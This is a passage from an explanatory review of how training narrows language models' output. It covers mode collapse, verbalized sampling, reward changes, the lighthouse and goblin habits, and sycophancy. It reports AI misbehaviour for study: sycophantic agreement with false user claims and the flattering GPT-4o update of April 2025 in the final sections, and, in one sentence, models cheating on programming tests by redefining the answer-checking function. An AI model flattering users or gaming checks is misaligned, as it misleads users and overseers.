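If fine-tuning mainly copies the variety of its examples, it should not always narrow a model's output. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models with the people or data they were supposed to imitate. Their measure was C(p) = Σ p(y)², the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. Suppose people answer a survey question 70% yes and 30% no. Two random people then agree with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If a model answers yes 95% of the time, two of its answers match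 with probability 0.905, which is 1.56 times the human figure. The model is too narrow if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models tested on opinion surveys had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples of real respondents' answers, all four models had medians within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer examples sometimes moved a model further from the human level. One model that started close to that level rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

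Models also produced too much variety in two other settings. Small models trained from scratch on an artificial language gave overly varied output when they had very little training data, because they had not yet learned which tokens were common. On programming problems, two Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers before fine-tuning, while two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models toward the human level.

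Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap in matching probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the target and q is the model. A model that has learned its target well must therefore have about the right amount of variety.

This seems to conflict with a result from Springer and colleagues, who found that variety fell further as they added fine-tuning examples. The results probably differ because answers from thousands of survey respondents are varied, whereas the example answers for an assistant are usually much more alike. In both cases, more data brought the model closer to what it was imitating. This implies that a larger fine-tuning set won't restore variety to an assistant if the new examples have the same narrow range as the old ones.

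### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling is a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of just one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any request, and when the request is for a distribution of jokes, that response contains several jokes instead of one particular joke.

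In tests, verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities, produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as asking for one answer at a time. On the Tulu 3 poem task, it kept 66.8% of the base model's variety after preference training, compared with 23.8% for single requests. But asking for several answers without probabilities gave much of the same gain. For jokes, the diversity score was 30.0% for single requests, 58.8% for a plain list and 62.5% for verbalized sampling. For poems, the scores were 11.4%, 18.3% and 21.9%.

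Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found even less benefit from the probabilities. They asked two models for as many answers as possible and scored the answers on quality and distinctness, giving no credit for repeats. Some questions had a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, and others were open-ended. The table gives scores after 50 answers, as a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns are low because the maximum for open-ended questions assumes 200 different good answers.

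| Prompt | Fixed answers, Llama 8B | Fixed answers, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List, in the user's message | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| List with probabilities, in the user's message | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| List, in the system prompt | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

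Liu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling does about as well as their plain list or worse, though their individual results are mixed. When the instructions were in the system prompt, where the original method puts them, asking for probabilities as well helped or made no difference. But a plain list requested in the user's message scored higher than either system-prompt version in every column. The two studies also measured different things, since the original study's variety scores did not include quality. Together, the studies suggest that most of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once.

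Liu and colleagues found that when models were asked for a list, their answers became shorter, and the quality fell as the list went on. Asking for a list also doesn't fully undo the effects of post-training. In the story experiment by Springer and colleagues, requesting several stories together increased variety, but the post-trained models' stories were still much less varied than the base models'.

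Even if verbalized sampling worked perfectly, it would bring back the skew in the pretraining data. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a US state, direct requests produced California 95% of the time, while verbalized sampling gave probabilities close to the frequencies of state names in a large public corpus. That is good for recovering what the base model learned, but someone who wanted a random state would still more often get the ones people write about most.

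### Changing the reward or the training data

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the reward during training, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It follows from the formula for the odds between two answers. For a and b to be equally likely at the optimum, their rewards have to differ by

r(a) − r(b) = β log(π_ref(b)/π_ref(a))

MARA uses as its anchor a good answer that is likely under the reference model, then raises the rewards of less likely good answers until the optimal trained model would produce each as often as the anchor. Suppose that the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, and that the reference model produces a common solution ten times as often as a rare one with the same reward. The rare solution needs a bonus of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, which multiplies its odds against the common one by ten and makes the two equally likely.

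The optimum then spreads probability evenly over all the good answers and stays close to the reference model where there are none. In principle, this would also cancel a typicality bonus if the less familiar answers scored well enough to count as good. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related change, dividing an outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. This gives rare successes more weight, and the model should end up producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

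Both methods need a scorer that can identify good answers, which is easier for mathematics problems than for stories. If the scorer accepts stories with an unnecessary dragon, neither method will remove the dragon. Spreading output evenly over individual answers can also favour some ideas over others. If there are 90 good ways to write a story about a lighthouse and 10 good ways to write one about a bakery, 90% of the stories at MARA's optimum will be about lighthouses.

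Changing the reward also comes too late to prevent losses of variety in supervised fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has made an answer so unlikely that the model never produces it during reinforcement learning, the bonus cannot reward it. To address the earlier stage, Springer and colleagues add a short description of the topic, setting and other content to each pretraining document, so that the model learns to write a description and then a text that fits it. During fine-tuning, they train the model on the answers but not on the descriptions, which leaves the model's wide range of subjects largely intact.

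In their story test, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter post-trained model and its base model. But the method has to start in pretraining, so developers can't add it to a model whose output has already narrowed.

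## Lighthouse keepers and goblins, two habits traced to training

Post-training narrows a model's output, but that does not explain why the output narrows to one subject rather than another. Two investigations in 2026 each looked for the source of one habit. Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's training data for the lighthouse keepers that several models write about, and OpenAI examined its own training process to find out why its models used goblins in metaphors. Hamilton and Mimno had the complete data but could not see what the training rewarded, while OpenAI could inspect the rewards but has not published its data.

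### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno sent four models five versions of one request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model. A fifth model picked out the characters' first names and professions and the settings from the stories. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least two of the four models used, then looked for the point where word frequency dropped sharply.

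The eleven words above that point were the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor; and one place, the lighthouse. At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and an Elias in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Of 272,600 stories that people posted to a writing forum on Reddit, only 235 (0.09%) mention a lighthouse. The models' rate is almost 600 times as high. The forum's writers were answering other users' prompts, so some of them couldn't choose their own subject, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

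The four models share a setting but differ in the names they favour, though the paper's abstract describes little difference between them. "Lighthouse" is common in all four, from 1,328 times per million words in GPT's stories to 9,012 in Claude's. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, at 10,752 times per million words, against 9 in Claude's. GPT preferred Mara and Olmo preferred Elara. A source common to all four developers could more easily explain the lighthouse than the three different favourite names.

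### Rates in Olmo's stories and in its data

Of the four models, only Olmo has public training data, so the most reliable output-to-data ratios use only its stories. The table gives occurrences per million words for seven of the 11 words. The last two columns show Olmo's rate divided by the rate in each part of its training data.

| Word | Olmo's stories | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training fiction | Ratio to web fiction | Ratio to post-training fiction |
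| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lighthouse | 1,958.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 426 | 194 |
| keeper | 713.5 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 49 | 71 |
| Elara | 6,625.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | about 5,500 | 61 |
| Elias | 893.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 223 | 17 |
| librarian | 304.4 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 52 | 26 |
| Mara | 84.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| conductor | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

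For the name Elias, the ratio to post-training fiction is 17. It rises to 46 for all four models together because Gemini wrote most of the Eliases. Olmo uses "conductor" less often than its training data do, so only the other models have a habit of using that word.

The names and the lighthouse seem to have different origins. Elara is 90 times as common in Olmo's post-training fiction as in its web fiction, so the post-training data already contained much of that skew. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training fiction as on the web, which leaves a 194-fold increase to explain.

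Errors in sorting fiction from non-fiction are unlikely to be the explanation. The researchers trained a classifier to do the sorting, and in a test with equal numbers of each, about a quarter of the texts it marked as fiction were not fiction. Removing such errors might raise the rates for fiction somewhat, but is very unlikely to raise them by a factor of 194.

### Why counting stories does not explain the habit

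Olmo 3's post-training data contain 78,958 stories, and Hamilton and Mimno found any of the 11 words in only 3,053 of them, just under 4%. The share rises from one stage to the next. (The counts by stage add up to slightly less than the total.)

| Stage | Stories | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference training | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
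| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

A model that reproduced this collection would use one of the words in about one story in 25, so frequency alone does not explain the habit, whether measured in novels, on the web or in the post-training data. When the researchers sorted the post-training stories into ten topics, the dominant ones included fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and several topics often featured crude or adult content. The lighthouse stories were too few to form a topic. An auditor trying to predict the model's defaults from overrepresented subjects would therefore have missed the lighthouse habit.

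The rising share is only weak evidence that the later stages matter more. For preference data, the researchers counted only the preferred answer in each pair, but the model learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected stories, the pairs would not train the model to favour lighthouses. For reinforcement learning, a count of stories in the dataset does not show which of the model's own attempts scored well.

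Frequency might also explain more if the test requests were compared only with similar requests in the training data. Every test request left the subject open, while many training requests were for something specific, such as a story about a particular cartoon character. Suppose that only 400 of the 78,958 training stories answered an open request, and that 200 of those had a lighthouse. A model that had learned its data perfectly would put a lighthouse in half the stories it wrote for "Write a story", even though only a tiny share of all the training stories had one. Seshadri and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between captions and prompts for image generators. Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction, which makes this explanation plausible, but they did not sort the training stories by the request that produced them.

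They conjecture that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the "safest" stories. This would explain why Olmo does not write cartoon fan fiction when it has a free choice. But it can't be the whole explanation. For 3,053 stories to make up 88.3% of what was left, training would have to rule out about 96% of all the stories, including nearly every harmless one that lacks the 11 words. Avoidance could be part of the explanation if something else, such as raters' typicality bias, then favoured lighthouses among the remaining stories.

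Nobody has retrained Olmo without those 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappear. The lighthouse study shows where the words occur in the training data, but not that the documents containing them caused the habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes the study as an end-to-end attribution of the habit to its source documents. An easier test, which needs no training, would be to ask the released Olmo model from each training stage for 1,000 stories and see at which stage the share with lighthouses jumps.

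### The goblins and the Nerdy personality

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" turned out to have risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the underlying rates alarming at the time, and it has not published them.

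Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced most of them to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and each choice added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other answers. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published do not mention any creatures.

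The company then looked at its reinforcement learning. Using Codex, it compared attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that did not, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to attempts containing either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This is good evidence that the reward helped produce the habit, although OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were or how large the advantage was. The size matters because an answer's odds change exponentially with its reward advantage. It is also unclear whether the signal favoured the word itself. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful, and the signal was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer noun and scoring the same answers again would test this. The distinction makes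 little difference to the growth of the habit, since reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that contributed nothing to the score.

### From one personality to the others

A third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, where that reward had never applied. To find out why, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers, they would rise from about 0.01% to 0.1% of the others. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy answers to the others.

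The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as training examples. Once the reward had made goblins more common, some of these examples contained goblins, and the next model learned to mention them under any personality. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with related tics such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

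The rise in GPT-5.5 doesn't show whether the reward or the recycled text mattered more. The model's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward may still have been in use alongside the recycled text. OpenAI has not reported a training run with only one of them.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used small open models to test when a habit learned under one prompt spreads to others. They told a model to include a goblin in every answer to 10,000 varied requests, then fine-tuned other copies of it on the answers. In each run, the same system prompt preceded every training example. They used three such prompts, including the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The table shows how often goblins then appeared under the training prompt and under other prompts, averaged over the three training prompts.

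| Training | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only with no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Only with one of the three prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt first, then with one of the three | 72.8% | 68.0% |

(In the first row, the "training prompt" is the one that the other two rows use.)

Goblin training under a distinctive prompt hardly spread to other prompts. But when the model had already been through goblin training with no system prompt, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Whether a habit spreads therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training. Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model keeps a default character underneath any role a prompt gives it. In their account, training affects every role if it changes the default character, but otherwise affects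 only the role being trained.

As a check, they measured how far each of 15 system prompts moved each model's internal activity from its activity with no system prompt, before any fine-tuning. The further a prompt moved the activity, the more a habit learned under that prompt stayed confined to it. Across the goblin habit and three other behaviours, the correlation averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

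This suggests how OpenAI's two routes could work together. Recycled goblins in the general fine-tuning data could have changed the default character, and the effects of later Nerdy rewards would then have spread more easily. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation, whereas OpenAI's reward only scored the model's own attempts. Their 0.4% is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because a rate can rise by the same proportion everywhere and still be tiny outside the Nerdy prompt if it started tiny there.

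### Why goblins?

The model must have mentioned goblins in some of its attempts before the reward could reinforce the habit. In its account, OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, but does not explain where the first creatures came from or why a reward for nerdy style would score goblins above robots.

The discussion of an online post called *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* includes the suggestion that fantasy creatures are a standard part of old hacker slang. The example given is an early manual for the Unix operating system, which tells readers that a gnome deep in the system is gathering the characters they type. If so, a model told to be nerdy would at first have mentioned such creatures because nerdy writing does, and the reward in training would then have made it mention them more often.

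OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across its products instead of clustering in one personality. This is evidence against a general fashion for goblins, but goblins could still be associated with nerdy text, and that association would cluster under a Nerdy prompt. Measuring how often the base model mentions goblins when it continues nerdy and ordinary passages would help test this, but only OpenAI can do that.

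*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reports a small test in which goblins appeared in one of ten single-turn chats with GPT-5, one of ten with GPT-5.1, and none with GPT-5.2, 5.4 or 5.5. The post treats these results as evidence that training on human feedback did not cause the habit, but ten chats are far too few to show that. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, ten chats will contain no goblins about 90% of the time, yet that rate would still produce a great many mentions at ChatGPT's scale.

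### Training on model-written text

OpenAI's loop is a special case of training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model wrote. The best-known warning about this practice is a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues from the same year, argues that models do not collapse if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it.

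A simple calculation shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose that a share p of n stories have a dragon. A model learns this share exactly and writes n new stories, which replace the old ones as training data for the next model, and so on. On average the share stays at p, but each round of sampling moves it a little by chance. The probability that a round contains no dragons at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 stories and p = 0.1%, that is 37%, and once the dragons have gone, no later model in the chain can learn about them. After T rounds, the variance of the share is

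p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵀ]

which climbs toward p(1 − p). That is the variance of a share that can only be 0 or 1, so in the end either every story has a dragon or none does.

Now suppose each new batch is added to the earlier stories instead of replacing them. The first synthetic batch makes up half the collection, the next a third, and the one after that a quarter. A batch that makes up 1/k of the collection adds at most p(1 − p)/(n k²) to the variance. The sum of 1/k² from k = 2 onward is 0.645, so the total variance is at most 0.645 p(1 − p)/n, however many rounds follow. The original dragon stories also stay in the collection, so the concept can't vanish from it.

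Neither version of this process favours dragons over anything else, however. The goblin loop does favour goblins, because a reward raises their odds between one round of data and the next. Suppose that the real data mention goblins at a rate p, that the reward multiplies the odds of a goblin by s, and that a share m of the next model's data is model-written. While goblins are rare, their rate x in the training data changes from one model to the next as

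x_next = (1 − m)p + m s x

If m × s is below 1, the rate in the data settles at (1 − m)p / (1 − m s). With p = 0.1%, s = 3 and a fifth of the data model-written, goblins settle at 0.2% of the data and 0.6% of the output. If two-fifths of the data are model-written, m × s is 1.2 and the rate keeps growing until goblins are no longer rare. A fuller calculation, which applies s exactly to the odds, puts the eventual level at about 10% of the data and 26% of the output, even though three-fifths of the data are still real. Keeping real data protects a model from losing concepts by chance, but it does not stop a habit that training rewards.

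Real training runs are less regular than this, because developers filter model-written answers before reusing them and the reward changes from one model to the next. But the calculation shows why mentions of goblins could multiply over several generations of models even if each training run increased them only slightly.

The lighthouse stories may have spread between companies in a similar way. Three-quarters of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data come from collections built on WildChat, a set of a million logged ChatGPT conversations, and the Think models' fine-tuning answers came from two other developers' models. A name that one model uses often could pass to another this way, which would fit the jump in the name Elara's frequency between web fiction and post-training fiction. But the 11 words appear in only 2.6% of the WildChat stories, compared with 20.4% of the 1,650 stories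 in one collection of instruction-following exercises.

### Removing the cause or banning the word

OpenAI took four measures to reduce its models' mentions of goblins. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, to address the cause, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, to break the loop. These two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex that tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted the wording the day before OpenAI explained the goblins.

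OpenAI's published figures stop at GPT-5.5, and there seems to be no public count for its later models, so it is unknown whether the new reward and the filtered data ended the habit or whether another verbal tic replaced it.

An instruction of this kind changes the model's output but leaves its default in place. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar instruction on a more serious behaviour, using a small model they had fine-tuned to accept every harmful request when it had no system prompt. A prompt telling it to refuse such requests reduced acceptance from 100% to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt. Word filters can also miss a concept that appears in another form. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something that looked more like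 a goblin.

The most thorough test of banning words concerns names in fiction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each from a set of five pictograms, and compared eight ways of writing them. In all they collected 44,782 stories. They measured the probability that two characters, drawn at random from everything a model had written by one method, share a name:

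SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the number of named characters. The sum splits neatly in two. One part comes from the model's old favourites, defined as names that made up at least 2% of its characters before any intervention, and the other part comes from all other names. The table shows both for four of the methods, averaged over 19 models, along with the share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in an official register of American names.

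| Method | Probability that two characters share a name | From old favourites | From other names | Registered names (English) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 7.3% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52.2% |
| List of 20 banned names | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20.2% |
| Reviewer model that checks a running count | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 37.7% |
| Rejecting any name above a 2% share | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 43.7% |

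The ban covered the 20 names each model used most often. It nearly eliminated them, but other names became about five times as concentrated as before. One model switched to Hemlock, and another, whose developers had already trained it to avoid overused phrases, switched to Fitzwilliam. The models also invented names. In German, the share of registered names fell from 42.7% to 8.7%.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that banned-word lists cut the total concentration by almost four-fifths, and that 87% of the remainder was on names outside the old favourites. They say the lists displace the concentration and do not remove it, which understates the reduction. The ban backfired for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which had seldom named its characters before. When it received the list, it began naming them, mostly Zorvath and Zephyrine, and its concentration nearly tripled. A vaguer instruction to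 avoid clichéd names had no measurable effect.

In the last row's method, the model first writes the story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each, as in verbalized sampling. A separate program keeps a count of every name used so far and picks the most likely set in which no name exceeds a 2% share. Because the count is always up to date, the limit also applies to new favourites. Most of the improvement came from the blanks and the five proposals, which cut the concentration by 89% on their own. Adding the count brought the reduction to 95%. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens per story.

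OpenAI's instruction covers more than a list of named creatures would, because it also bans all other animals and creatures. That should make the model less likely to replace goblins with badgers, though it would not prevent a switch to wizards. Removing the reward behind the habit is a better remedy where the developer can find it, because the training then no longer favours a substitute. This remedy is not yet available for the lighthouse habit, because nobody has identified what in Olmo's training favours it.

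Zhao and colleagues propose a KL penalty that could help developers keep a habit inside one personality. While the model trains under one prompt, the penalty keeps its behaviour under no system prompt close to what it was before. In their goblin experiment with a generic assistant prompt, this cut the rate of goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in the other, without reducing it under the training prompt. The penalty's effect may be harder to confine in reinforcement learning. When a model learned to cheat on programming problems by redefining the function that checked its answers, the penalty reduced cheating from about 50% to 0.2% even under the training prompt. That is useful against cheating, but a developer who wanted to keep goblins in one personality might lose them there too.

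Fixing the names does not make the stories more varied. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues left out the pictograms and let the models choose the subjects, the stories became more alike in meaning, and an instruction to avoid clichés barely changed that. The instruction didn't make sentence openings more varied either, and in one set of stories it raised the share that began with the most common opening from 32.5% to 53.8%.

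## Sycophancy as a default learned from preference data

A sycophantic model agrees with its users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. For example, it may confirm a user's mistaken date for a battle even though it gives the right date when asked directly. Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model goes along with something it should have corrected or qualified.

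The usual explanation is that raters slightly favour agreeable answers, so a reward model trained on their judgements learns to score agreement highly. Optimisation against the reward model then exaggerates the preference, much as a reward for playful style increased mentions of goblins. Evidence supports each step, but researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from this process.

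### How much raters favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided the first detailed evidence, from tests of five assistants. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

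To see whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the model

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ records which answer has more of feature i, αᵢ is the weight of that feature, and σ converts the sum into a probability. No feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

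Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the same question in three datasets. They used a model to grade each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who judged the answers | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
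| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in the first two datasets. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so these data don't show a general human preference for false agreement. However, a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to score agreement highly, even when the claim is false.

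### The condition for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the optimum of KL-penalised training, in which exp(r/β) weights each answer by its reward r. (Their own β is the inverse of the penalty strength β used here.) Suppose a user states something false, and the reference model agrees with probability p. After training, the probability changes by

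p* − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that agree, m₀ is the same average over those that correct the user, and Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀. Sycophancy rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller.

If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, its reward is higher than the other answer's by ln(56/44), or 0.24. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 11. Like DeepDream, it can only strengthen a response the model already gives. It would raise the share of false claims a model agrees with from 30% to about 83%, but from 0.1% to only 1.1%.

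When the penalty is strong, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. With a weak penalty, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose 30% of answers agree before training, and every correction has a reward of 0.2, while one agreeing answer in ten has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The average reward is then 0.2 for corrections and 0.1 for agreeing answers. With a strong penalty (β = 10), agreement falls slightly, to 29.8%. With a weak one (β = 0.1), it rises to 99%, because training concentrates on the few agreeing answers with a reward of 1.

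Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward for agreement back to the raters. Only pairs that compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one matter. If the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, agreement has the higher average reward when the average log-odds in its favour are positive. Agreement can therefore win most pairs and still have the lower average reward. Suppose it wins 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but the tenth correction is so clear that it wins 99% of the time. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09, so the reward favours correction. Including users from both sides of a debate does not help, since raters can favour agreement with each.

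To see how often real reward models meet the condition, the researchers took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the remaining majority, where corrections scored higher. The effect of training therefore depends on which prompts it uses.

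Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents such agreement from increasing is β ln(m₁/m₀), which in the 56% example is 0.24, equal to the lead that agreement had. The method needs a detector that reliably recognises agreement during training, which is difficult when a user only implies a view. The researchers did not train a model with the penalty.

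### Flattery among the other surface features

Reward models also respond to features that have little to do with quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the same public data.

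In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models favored lists more often, choosing the list version in 89.5% of the test pairs, but they disagreed with human judges on only about 13% of those pairs. The models and judges disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, and 39.4% of the time on average across all five features.

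For sycophancy, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. But the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random half the time. Despite the similar totals, they agreed poorly about when flattery is acceptable. Language models used directly as judges chose the flattering version much more often, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choosing it about 75–85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with a model may therefore increase the pressure toward sycophancy.

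As a remedy, the researchers added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the feature, such as jargon, and the preferred answer did not. They made these by taking existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and rewriting the rejected one to include it. With these pairs added, the reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1.

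For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models already favoured flattery less than people did. With 100 pairs, the change could also be due to chance. Reversed pairs help when a reward model overvalues a feature that people dislike, but it is less clear what they should correct when people themselves are divided.

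### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, and included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

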